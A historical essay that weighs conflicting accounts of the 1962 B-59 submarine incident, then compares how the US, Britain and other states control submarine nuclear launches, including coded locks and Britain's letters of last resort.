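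In mid-afternoon an aircraft spotted the submarine's snorkel, the tube that drew in air for its diesel engines while it was submerged. Three helicopters soon located the submarine by sonar, and then the destroyers *Beale*, *Cony* and *Bache* arrived. Aircraft had already been dropping signalling charges, and the destroyers dropped more. Stricker writes that the *Beale* made contact at 4.49 p.m. and that B-59 surfaced at 8.59 p.m., although he misdates the encounter to 29 October.

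John Peterson, an officer on the *Beale*, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to practice charges. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which stopped the grenades from going off until the tubes fell apart deep in the water, close to the hull. Drent notes that grenades and practice charges were about equally powerful and that the US Navy routinely used both in exercises with its own submarines. But an American crew in an exercise would have known that the explosions were harmless. Peterson acknowledged that they might have sounded very different to the men in B-59.

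Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team aboard B-59, said that it was like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. Soviet engineers had designed the Foxtrots for cold northern seas, and the crew was already suffering. Mozgovoi published Orlov's account in 2002, and the National Security Archive has it in English as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. It gives temperatures of 45 to 50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C in the engine room. Only the emergency lights were working. Carbon dioxide had reached a dangerous level, and the duty officers fainted one after another, "falling like dominoes".

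After about four hours of this, Orlov recalled, the Americans dropped something stronger, and the crew thought it was the end. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, became furious. He sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to assemble it for use. He shouted that war might already have broken out above them, and that they would die but sink all the American ships. Then he got his anger under control, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. The crew gave the sonar signal for surfacing, and the destroyers slowed down.

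It was dark by then. Five destroyers soon surrounded B-59, and aircraft flew over it repeatedly with bright lights to take photographs. Arkhipov said in his 1997 talk that the aircraft passed only 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure where he and Savitsky were standing, and fired more than 300 shells in all. One pilot switched on powerful searchlights one to three seconds before opening fire. The light hurt the men's eyes, and Savitsky was too shocked to give an order or understand what was happening. When he could see again, it became clear that the aircraft was firing past and alongside the submarine. Aircraft made 12 passes altogether, and the later ones worried the crew less.

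Arkhipov said that after the first burst of fire, the captain could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking. Once the submarine was under water, he said, nobody aboard would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it. He complained of the searchlights as a provocation, but if his account is right, they may also have helped by stopping Savitsky from reacting at once.

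Mozgovoi's sources blamed the gunfire on the carrier's Tracker aircraft, but Drent does not believe the Trackers fired. They carried rockets but no machine guns, and the crews' post-flight reports do not mention firing any rockets. Sherwin found the story believable, and suggested that a crew might not have heard about the ban on opening fire or might have wanted to show the Russians who had won. Either reason could explain why a crew fired, but not which weapon it used. Arkhipov did not say which type of aircraft fired, and he listed Neptune patrol aircraft as well as Trackers among those overhead, so Drent's argument weakens Arkhipov's account without disproving it.

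When the crew of the *Cony* asked B-59's crew by flashing light to identify their vessel, the Soviet crew replied "Korabl X" ("Ship X"). They recharged the batteries under American escort for about two days. They made a dummy radar target out of packing cases, then dived without warning on 29 October and escaped.

### Three accounts that do not match

Ketov gave a different account from Orlov's in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive. According to the Archive's summary of the interview (National Security Archive, 2022), Ketov said that Savitsky panicked after B-59 had surfaced. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

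| Witness | Where he was | What Savitsky did | What ended the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | While submerged, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo | Savitsky controlled himself and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Ketov | Aboard B-4 | After surfacing, called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo | The stairway was blocked and Arkhipov called him back |
| Arkhipov | With Savitsky on the conning tower | After surfacing, was too dazzled to give any order | Savitsky saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |

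Orlov's and Ketov's accounts conflict if they describe the same moment. Orlov has Savitsky giving the order directly to the officer responsible for the torpedo, while Ketov said that it never reached him. Savitsky may have lost his nerve twice that evening, once before surfacing and once after, but the evidence for two separate scares would be thin. Orlov does not say where he was when Savitsky shouted, and Ketov was on another submarine and must have heard the story from someone else. Sources also disagree about the time of the order. Sherwin puts it at 5 p.m., soon after the destroyers arrived, whereas Orlov places it after hours of bombardment.

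Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the navigation group, later gave their own accounts. According to the Archive, both confirmed that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, although neither was on the conning tower. They spoke after Orlov's story had become well known, which could have influenced what they remembered. Still, three crew members, including Orlov, said that Savitsky wanted the weapon.

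Burr and Blanton reported that the other captains did not believe in 2002 that he would have given such an order. Ketov evidently accepted by 2012 that he had. In December 1962, the captains had written a draft report for their superiors, and Arkhipov was probably its main author. It described the American pursuit at length but did not mention an incident on B-59. The Archive concludes that the captains meant to keep the incident secret. They had good reason to, but the report would look the same if they had seen nothing worth reporting.

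Arkhipov is the only witness known to have been beside Savitsky on the conning tower, and he was trying to protect the navy's reputation. He was angry about the 1995 newspaper article that had made the story public, which was based on Mozgovoi's interviews with Orlov, and he saw it as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He did not mention his own role, and the word "nuclear" appears in his talk only in the article's headline. The Archive treats his remarks about an emergency dive as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo. That may be what he had in mind, but his example also fits a conventional torpedo. The instruction he had just quoted would have allowed a captain who believed he was under attack to fire one, and sinking an American destroyer that night would have been dangerous even without a nuclear weapon.

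Drent warns that both books contain some tall stories, and considers one of these stories, in which the crew of an American destroyer passed bread and cigarettes to B-59, almost certainly untrue. Translation is another difficulty. In the Archive's English text, Savitsky orders an officer to assemble the torpedo. In a 2002 news report, the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, the order is to arm it, and in Sherwin's version it is to arm and load it. All three versions go back to Orlov, but each describes the torpedo as a little closer to being fired than the one before.

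### Did three officers have to agree?

In the best-known version of the story, B-59 could fire its nuclear torpedo only if three officers agreed; two voted in favour, and Arkhipov refused. This version spread from the Havana conference of October 2002, which the National Security Archive organised with the Cuban government to mark the crisis's fortieth anniversary. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a news report from the conference, credited "the intervention of a third officer" with stopping an attack. It also quoted Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". A day later, Sullivan's *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba* attributed the full story of the three-officer vote to Orlov.

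Orlov may have said this in Havana, but Sullivan was paraphrasing him. The account that Mozgovoi published that year mentions no rule or vote. It says only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, not that Maslennikov wanted to fire.

Other writers have changed the rule when repeating it. On the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), it is a private agreement among the three officers that, if they could not reach Moscow, they would use the weapon only by unanimous vote. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) applies the rule to the other submarines too, but warns that the details are controversial and that this is how people usually tell the story.

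Savranskaya also said in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky. She has studied the subject for many years and interviewed veterans, so her opinion carries more weight than the popular accounts. But the requirement does not appear in the written rule that Mozgovoi described or in the three cases that Ketov remembered. Shumkov's weapons officer told him to get permission from headquarters, not consent from his colleagues.

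The evidence for a formal veto is therefore weak. Savitsky did need other people's cooperation, because the officer responsible for the torpedo had to prepare it. A captain who had just consulted two senior colleagues would also have found it awkward to ignore them. Arkhipov was hard to ignore because he was chief of staff of the brigade to which all four submarines belonged and held the same rank as Savitsky. Drent describes him as sharing command. National Geographic and Stricker call him the flotilla's commander, a post that would have let him overrule Savitsky, but someone else commanded the brigade.

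### What made the situation dangerous, and what ended it

The Soviet navy put nuclear torpedoes on submarines that the Americans were likely to find. To reach Cuba on time, the Foxtrot-class submarines had to average about ten knots, twice the speed at which they could stay hidden. They also had to come up regularly to recharge their batteries, which took much longer than usual because their cooling systems worked badly in warm water. Once the US Navy found a submarine, it could follow until the batteries ran down. Anyone planning the voyage could have foreseen that a captain might end up exhausted and surrounded, with a nuclear weapon aboard.

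The loose oral instructions were especially risky in that position. A captain who remembered Rassokha's advice could believe that his superiors wanted him to fire first, even if his situation did not quite fit any of the three cases. Savitsky had no contact with Moscow, so he could not ask whether war had broken out. He had to judge from the explosions around him, which would have seemed like signs of war.

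Under the American notice, four or five small explosions meant "surface and identify yourself". If Savitsky had known this, he could have counted the explosions and considered that they might be a signal rather than an attack. The pattern might still have been hard to recognise, because several ships and aircraft were dropping charges for hours. The Americans did not know how much depended on whether he could tell the difference. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis*, Savranskaya (2005) drew on interviews and declassified documents to conclude that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. She found it almost as disturbing that US forces were unaware of the threat.

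Several things ended the danger, and their relative importance depends on which witness is right. In Orlov's account, Savitsky first restrained himself and then talked with his colleagues. Ketov mostly credited Arkhipov and the delay on the stairway. B-59's batteries would also have forced it to surface soon, whatever Savitsky wanted, and once he was on the conning tower he could see what the Americans were doing.

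Arkhipov's presence aboard B-59 was only partly luck, though Sherwin attributes it to "a random selection process". Drent explains that the brigade's commander and staff officers had spread themselves across the four submarines for the voyage, so it was no accident that B-59 had a second senior officer aboard. Chance may have decided that it was Arkhipov and not someone more excitable. The officers were travelling to a new base, and nothing suggests that the navy put them aboard to restrain the captains.

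### How close did Savitsky come to firing?

The strong reading of the evidence is that Savitsky would have fired the torpedo if Arkhipov had not been there, and that this could have started a nuclear war. Sherwin tells the story this way, with Arkhipov stepping in just as the crew is about to launch. His account fits with other recent histories, which, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, an essay on the literature, tend to present the crisis as a near-catastrophe avoided by luck.

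This reading is right only if Savitsky was ready to go from preparing the torpedo to launching it, and the officer with the keys was ready to obey him. Neither Orlov nor Ketov says that Savitsky gave an order to fire. If he had launched the torpedo, Burr and Blanton write, the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons, and American carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges aboard. McNamara said, a little more cautiously, that an attack on a US ship could easily have grown into a full nuclear exchange. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, both wanted to avoid war, but they would have had very little time to establish that a captain had acted without orders.

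One interpretation is that Savitsky, who was exhausted, lost his temper for a few minutes and then recovered. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* reports that some people hold this view, and notes that the warhead needed some preparation, which would have given him time to calm down. Events on B-130 support this interpretation. In Huchthausen's account, Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo tubes, including the one with the nuclear torpedo, to impress the political officer. He later told his subordinates that he had never intended to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky may also have given his order without having decided to fire.

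Even if the weak reading is right, the crew could have caused a disaster without anyone deciding to attack. Orlov thought the main danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing machinery. Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who wrote a major study of naval operations in the crisis, also worried more about something like an accidental torpedo launch than a deliberate one. An order to prepare a nuclear torpedo makes such an accident more likely even if the captain gives it only for show.

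The testimony of three crew members is reasonably good evidence that Savitsky called for the torpedo. It is much weaker evidence that he would have fired it, and nobody recorded what Arkhipov said to him. If he would have fired it, the safeguard that mattered was a colleague of equal rank who was willing to argue. But he might have stopped by himself, with Arkhipov and Maslennikov only making it easier. Either way, Moscow did nothing to stop him because it did not know what was happening. The written rule did not prevent him from giving the order, though it may have made his officers slower to act on it.

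In Orlov's account, Savitsky shouted that the crew would "not disgrace our Navy", and he had reason to worry that his superiors might see restraint as a disgrace. Stricker cites evidence that at least some officers in the Soviet command would have preferred the submarines to use their weapons rather than let the Americans force them to the surface.

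## Who can launch the missiles on a nuclear-armed submarine?

B-59's captain could probably have fired his nuclear torpedo with the help of only his own crew. Since the 1990s, the crew of an American ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) have needed a code from outside the submarine to launch their missiles. British crews still carry everything they need. In both navies the captain has to wait for a decision by the head of government, although a British captain may have to act on a letter from the prime minister if an attack has destroyed the government. The two countries therefore differ mainly in what a crew could do if it broke the rules.

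### From the president to the submarine

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask military leaders for advice but doesn't need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses one of these plans or, if there is time, asks US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, for an alternative. The president then proves his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit", and gives the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.

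Officials disagree about the secretary of defense's role at this point. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of nine nuclear-armed countries, cites a Pentagon official who testified in 2017 that the order passes through the secretary. It also cites William Perry, a former secretary, who said the order can go straight to the commanders and the secretary has no authority to stop it. A submarine captain can only check whether the message is genuine, and has no way of knowing who was in the room or what they advised.

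Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. SSBNs slightly reduce the pressure to decide quickly, because those at sea might survive an attack and the president could use them later.

Staff ashore send the order to the submarine as an emergency action message. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the network supporting the president's authority includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1988), the arrangement rested on positive control, under which the message had to come from the president or a successor. Nothing aboard submarines physically enforced this rule in 1988.

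When the message arrives, at least two people have to check that it comes from someone entitled to send it. They do this by comparing part of the message with a sealed authenticator, a packet of codes that the submarine has carried since it left port. *Thrawn Rickle 33*, a 1993 column defending the system as it then stood, describes "two-man control" over everything connected with launch authorisation, so that no one person could bring the necessary parts together. The two people were not allowed to become close friends. If they did, they had to report it and accept reassignment or face dismissal. The rule makes sense because two people are a much weaker safeguard if one will do whatever the other suggests.

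The captain and the weapons officer also have separate controls for firing. The captain turns a key that gives permission to fire, and the weapons officer, in another compartment, has the trigger. PBS NewsHour reporters watched a shortened drill aboard USS *Pennsylvania* in which the crew simulated launching three missiles and the weapons officer held a black trigger that looked like a joystick. Other crew members have to bring the submarine to the right depth and prepare the missiles, so a captain who wanted to launch without orders would need their help as well as the weapons officer's.

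### The lock on American submarines

Before the 1990s, a US submarine crew was required to have the president's permission to launch but could physically launch without it. The codes aboard were authentication codes, which Lewis and Tertrais distinguish from enabling codes, which unlock a missile or a warhead. Officers can use an authentication code to find out that an order is false, but they can skip this check if they have already decided to launch. They can't unlock a weapon that requires an enabling code unless they have the code.

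The United States already had coded locks on its land-based missiles and bombers. A lock looked riskier on a submarine because its radio links were weaker. The article from the U.S. Naval Institute warned that accurate Soviet weapons could destroy some of the communications facilities that SSBNs depended on. A rebuttal of such criticism, published by the Naval Submarine League, dismissed as myths the claims that SSBN communications were "few, fragile and one-way" and that the Navy had too few safeguards against an unauthorised launch. But more reliable communications would also have made it less risky to add a lock.

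In the early 1990s Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, set up a committee to look for weaknesses in the control of nuclear weapons. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. Much of its 1992 report is still secret, but the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the published parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee had to consider both halves of the always/never dilemma. The threat of a massive surprise attack had almost disappeared by then, which made it easier to give more weight to "never".

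The committee studied coded locks that would prevent a launch, and devices that would destroy a missile in flight if somebody had fired it by mistake or without permission. NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon adopted the locks for submarines, but very little public information about what happened to the second idea. In September 1994, the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced a recommendation to put coded control devices on all US nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, by 1997. According to NTI, the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997.

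The government has not published the design. Outside analysts usually describe a safe aboard the submarine that contains a part needed for launch, with a combination that arrives in the emergency action message. If that is right, the lock is on the submarine's launch equipment and not inside each warhead, so it is not strictly a permissive action link. A crew with enough time and tools might defeat it more easily than a lock built into the weapon. It would still stop a captain acting on impulse, or a group of officers who had agreed to break the rules but could not open the safe.

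The lock hardly hinders a loyal American crew, because under positive control the crew waits for an order anyway, and the combination can travel in the same message. A crew that never receives the message would not have fired even without a lock. The lock does add some ways for a legitimate launch to fail. The part of the message with the combination might arrive garbled, as the order to HMS *Conqueror* did in 1982, or the survivors of an attack might include somebody entitled to give the order but nobody who has the codes. These problems are much smaller than those the same lock would cause for a navy that expected its captains to fire without receiving any message.

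### From the prime minister to the submarine

Britain is such a navy. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, described the British procedure in *United Kingdom* (2019), an essay limited to public information. He writes that only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis the prime minister may name deputies who could decide if he or she died. Military officers explain whether an option is practicable but have no formal part in deciding whether to use it. The United States has no part in the decision either, although Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, quotes an official reply stating that the US government cannot veto a British launch.

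Once the prime minister has chosen a set of targets, officials draft a firing message. It contains the date and time of launch, any special instructions, and codes that identify the targets to the submarine's weapon system. The prime minister authenticates the message at a secure site, usually a bunker deep under the Ministry of Defence in London. From then on, two operators handle it at every stage.

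The message reaches the submarine through Northwood, the headquarters that sent *Conqueror* its orders in the Falklands War. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said that the organisation running the deterrent submarines works in a bunker there. According to Cheng's *Britain's Nuclear Command, Control and Operations*, the usual chain of command runs from the prime minister through the defence secretary, the head of the navy and the commander of the fleet. In wartime, however, the order to use nuclear weapons would go directly from the prime minister to Northwood.

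Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate the message. They decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material, which match the sets that two other officers used in the prime minister's presence. The captain then takes the submarine to a place where it can launch undetected by an enemy, and waits for the ordered time. Lists of target data are already in the crew's computers, and Cheng reports that loading the data into the missiles takes between three and ten minutes.

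Gower writes that the missiles have had no targets since 1994 and that the submarine on patrol is at several days' notice to fire. The government could shorten that period in a crisis without an enemy noticing, because a submarine is always at sea.

Nobody can recall or destroy a British missile after launch, and the crew might not receive a message cancelling the order before then. Officials would therefore advise a prime minister with any doubt to delay the firing message until the last safe moment, rather than send it early and rely on a second message to cancel it. Dönitz's ceasefire order in 1945 illustrates the risk of relying on a second message, since some of his captains were still attacking ships days later.

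Gower says the British system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years. This is strong evidence that the system works in peacetime, but nobody can test whether it would work after a nuclear attack.

### Why Britain decided against locks

A British crew could complete all these steps without a code from London. A member of the House of Lords asked in 1995 whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks, but the minister declined to discuss the arrangements (Hansard, 1995). In 2007 the BBC reported that British captains could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office, and the Ministry of Defence defended the practice.

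The Royal Navy had argued years earlier that its officers' loyalty made locks unnecessary. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, relayed the BBC's account of a proposal to fit these locks, called permissive action links, to British weapons. The Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers "may, in difficult circumstances, act in defiance of their clear orders". Officials dropped the plan, and the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs never received them either.

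The Royal Navy's argument that loyal officers make a lock unnecessary is weak. The lock is there for the rare disloyal officer, whom nobody can identify in advance. A loyal officer can also misunderstand the situation while trying to obey, as Savitsky may have done when he called for B-59's nuclear torpedo. The Navy also did not apply its argument consistently, since it requires two officers to check the firing message.

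AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes a different argument from the ministry, that locks of this kind "are not relevant" to Trident because a launch needs a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150. This is a real safeguard, but it is weaker than the figure of 150 suggests, because only a few officers handle the message and the rest have to trust them. Crews regularly practise the whole procedure up to a simulated launch, so most people aboard would be carrying out a familiar routine. A crew member could refuse to take part, but would first have to notice that something was wrong.

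Gower gives a better reason for the absence of locks, which is that under the policy of last resort a captain may have to carry out the prime minister's letter when nobody is left to send a code. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) describes the same problem, that deterrence would fail if an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the government quickly enough. Britain could lock the missiles and keep the code in a safe aboard, but then the crew would have the code. Such a lock might slow down an impulsive captain, but not a determined group of officers. Britain has accepted a greater risk of unauthorised launch so that its submarines can still retaliate if London is destroyed.

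### Eisenhower's instructions

The United States dealt with the danger that an attack could destroy its government partly through predelegation. In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower first allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons in air defence, where they might have only minutes to stop a bomber. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for top commanders, as described in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). An official appeals panel declassified the instructions themselves in April 2001; the National Security Archive (2001) had been requesting them since 1993.

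Eisenhower attached conditions. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from President and the Bomb, summarises a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to necessary military targets and to weapons of the necessary size and number. They had to tell the president immediately if they used a nuclear weapon.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, turned the policy into separate instructions for each commander. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published with many deletions, covers the case of a nuclear attack on the United States and requires the commander to confirm by a set procedure that the attack had happened. The parallel instructions for the head of the bomber force, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, add that communication with the Joint Chiefs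 must be impossible. Losing contact with Washington was therefore not enough without evidence of an attack.

The Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. A submarine's missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The first US SSBN did not go on patrol until November 1960, so Eisenhower approved the 1959 instructions before anyone had experience commanding such a force.

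John F. Kennedy inherited the arrangement, and top commanders still had the instructions during the most dangerous confrontations of the early 1960s. Documents from Lyndon Johnson's presidency show that it continued after Kennedy. According to the National Security Archive, presidents were willing to allow almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances, hoping to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

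In a 2013 report to Congress, quoted by Lewis and Tertrais, the Pentagon described the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons as "consistent with decades-long practice". For some years, however, other people could also have given the order, though the Pentagon could reply that they would have been using authority the president had given them. Eisenhower delegated this authority to the secretary of defense and to senior commanders with large staffs, many sources of information and responsibility for whole regions or forces. A submarine captain out of contact had none of these, so Eisenhower's instructions are poor evidence that presidents trusted captains to decide on nuclear war.

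### Russia, France, China and India

Russia and France resemble the United States. Lewis and Tertrais write that the decision belongs to the president in both countries, and they list both, along with the United States and Pakistan, as countries known to use enabling codes. AFP also reported in 2007 that Russian and French officers needed a secret code from their leader to arm the weapons.

Russia also has a system called Perimetr, intended to make retaliation possible after an attack on its leaders. Someone has to switch it on, and a person remains part of the decision. The common description of Perimetr as a machine that would launch missiles by itself confuses it with a Soviet idea that nobody implemented, according to Lewis and Tertrais (2019) in *Pressing the Button*.

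Much less is public about China. Euronews (2017) reported that, according to a 2004 Chinese military text, the authority to order a launch lay with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, or perhaps with its chair alone. The chair is also China's president. In a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Chinese government says strict laws and "reliable technical means" prevent any unauthorised or accidental launch. The statement mentions storage, transport and training, but not submarines on patrol or whether their crews need a code.

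In India, a political council chaired by the prime minister must authorise a nuclear strike, and the prime minister makes the final decision. Neither India nor China is on Lewis and Tertrais's list of countries known to use enabling codes, but their weapons may still have locks that their governments keep secret.

Both countries have traditionally relied on a simpler safeguard, storing most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. A missile crew without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war. This safeguard does not work for a submarine on patrol, because the crew cannot return to a depot for warheads after an attack has begun. British warheads, for instance, stay on the missiles throughout a submarine's commission, which lasts about ten years.

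India commissioned its first SSBN, INS *Arihant*, in 2016, and China has been enlarging its own fleet. A government with a new or growing fleet can keep its submarines in port, or send them out without warheads, until there is a crisis. But loading warheads and leaving port then could look like preparation for an attack, and the submarines would be easy targets until they left. If the government sends them out armed in peacetime, it has to rely on a lock or on the crew to prevent an unauthorized launch. China has also been raising the readiness of its land-based nuclear forces. South Asian Voices (2026) reports that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and has filled silos with missiles it can launch quickly.

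### What each safeguard can stop

Each of the main safeguards deals well with some failures and does nothing about others.

| Safeguard | Rogue captain | False message | Misread situation | Destroyed government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring an order | Little help, since a rogue captain ignores rules | No help, since a forgery looks like an order | Stops a loyal captain from acting on a mistake, but not a leader | Prevents retaliation unless a successor or earlier instructions exist |
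| Authentication | Helps only if other officers insist on it | Stops it, unless the sender has the codes | No help, since a genuine order can rest on a false alarm | May block a survivor who lacks the codes |
| Several people | Stops a captain acting alone, but not a group | May catch an error in checking | Helps if somebody disagrees and speaks up | Little effect |
| Lock with the code held ashore | Stops the captain and the whole crew | Stops it, unless the sender has the code | Stops the crew from acting on a mistake, but not a leader | Prevents retaliation unless somebody with the code survives |

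None of the four would stop a launch that a president or prime minister ordered because of a false alarm. The message would be genuine, the officers would authenticate it correctly, and the code would open the lock. The launch would be stopped at that stage only if somebody refused to carry out the order.

A navy can give a lock's code to more people in more places, so that the lock is less of an obstacle to launching after an attack on the government. But then more people could misuse the code or have it stolen by an enemy.

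### Have navies entrusted captains with nuclear war?

The US Navy trusted its submarine captains and their officers with the physical ability to launch missiles without authorisation from 1960 until about 1997, and the Royal Navy has done so since 1968. There is no public record of any of them attempting an unauthorised launch, which gives some support to the Royal Navy's confidence in its officers.

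We can learn much less from the record about captains' judgement. They had orders not to launch until somebody else had decided, so they showed that they could wait. The record also comes from crews who were hiding successfully in peacetime, and no SSBN crew is known to have been in Savitsky's position. Because a captain needed several other people to launch, we also cannot tell how much of the record to credit to captains and how much to the procedure.

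An SSBN captain has wide authority over how to carry out a launch order but almost none over targets, because the order specifies them. The lieutenant commanders and commanders who captained submarines in the Second World War chose which ships to sink. A modern SSBN captain has far more destructive weapons but does not even choose when to launch them. Navies gave captains less discretion as the weapons became more dangerous, and the US Navy later took away their physical ability to launch without outside help.

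Captains have kept more power to refuse. Lewis and Tertrais mention reports that US captains should contact headquarters if a launch order arrives unexpectedly and seems out of character. At least one captain has said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification, though he would have to risk transmitting to ask for them. But Lewis and Tertrais think the armed forces would carry out a launch order in the vast majority of cases, particularly during a crisis.

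Robert Forsyth, a former British submarine commander, went further in a comment on Gower's essay. He had served on SSBNs carrying Polaris, the missile Britain used before Trident, and wrote that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack. He argued that a captain is legally responsible for a launch and must do more than check that the order is genuine, yet may not know what the targets are or how many civilians would die.

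Gower was appalled, and replied that if the story was true, the two officers had broken the prime minister's trust and left a "gaping hole" in the security of Britain and NATO. Forsyth was writing decades later, and nobody can know what he would have done if he had received a real order. But the Navy had sent him to sea without knowing about the agreement, and none of its checks against unauthorised launch could have revealed it.

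## What do Britain's letters of last resort leave to the captain?

A letter of last resort is a British prime minister's sealed instruction to the captain of an SSBN, for use if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. British captains normally wait for a firing message from London. If nobody were left to send one, a captain would have to work out why no message had come, open the letter and follow its instructions. As far as the public knows, no captain has had to do this.

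### Who writes the letters

In 2015 Prime Minister David Cameron confirmed to Parliament that each incoming prime minister gives written instructions to the captains of nuclear-armed submarines. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015), he said this was one of a new prime minister's first actions and declined to comment further on the process.

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and so had new letters to write. According to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), published that day, the head of the armed forces and other officers bring a new prime minister a set of draft letters. The prime minister can use one or write something else, and the room has a shredder for leftover drafts and notes. Gower writes that Cabinet Office staff give the briefing, so perhaps both groups take part. The prime minister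 then writes the same letter by hand four times, once for each submarine.

The historian Peter Hennessy and the BBC journalist Richard Knight visited HMS *Vanguard*, one of the four submarines, for a radio documentary. They reported that the letter was in a safe inside another safe in the control room (Hennessy and Knight, 2008). The captain and the second-in-command each had part of the combination, so neither could get at the letter alone.

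Officials destroy the old letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office have both said they hold no letters from earlier prime ministers, according to 20 Working Days' *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (2026), an article based on freedom of information requests. So historians will probably never be able to check what the letters said.

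A submarine on patrol cannot easily collect a new letter. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) says that Tony Blair was irritated in 1997 to learn that a submarine had sailed with a letter from his predecessor, John Major. Patrols in 2022 lasted about 130 days, so Liz Truss, who was prime minister for 50 days that year, may never have had a letter at sea. The Ministry of Defence's *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister* (2019) acknowledges that the ministry knows how new letters reach a submarine on patrol, but withholds the answer on security grounds. Unless a letter can be replaced at sea, the captain on patrol when Burnham took office was carrying instructions from Keir Starmer.

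### When may a captain open one?

The best evidence is a secret brief that officials wrote in the 1980s for a possible new prime minister. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), an article on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes it at length. The brief appears to date from the 1983 election, since The National Archives' *Arrangements for briefing a new Prime Minister* lists a file of nuclear briefs drafted that spring in case the government changed. They weren't needed because Margaret Thatcher won.

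The brief describes two envelopes. A captain was to open the first if there were indications of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It contained the fleet commander's instructions on when to open the second, which held the prime minister's letter. Those further conditions are still secret.

President Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders required evidence of an attack as well as a loss of contact. Under the British rule, silence alone was enough, but only to open the first envelope. That rule applied to submarines that carried Polaris missiles, and the government has not published its replacement. Gower, who worked on the system until 2014, says only that the captain must complete an exhaustive, many-stage process that takes considerable time.

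Hennessy made public the most famous of the reported checks, which is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he wrote that the captain's final check would be to tune in to *Today*, the station's morning news programme, and that the captain would open the orders after "a highly secret number of days" without it. Hennessy and Knight later mentioned Radio 4 as one of a complicated series of checks, although nobody they interviewed would explain the exact procedure. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes the crew first listening for various levels of naval and ministry command. The brief, as quoted, does not mention the BBC.

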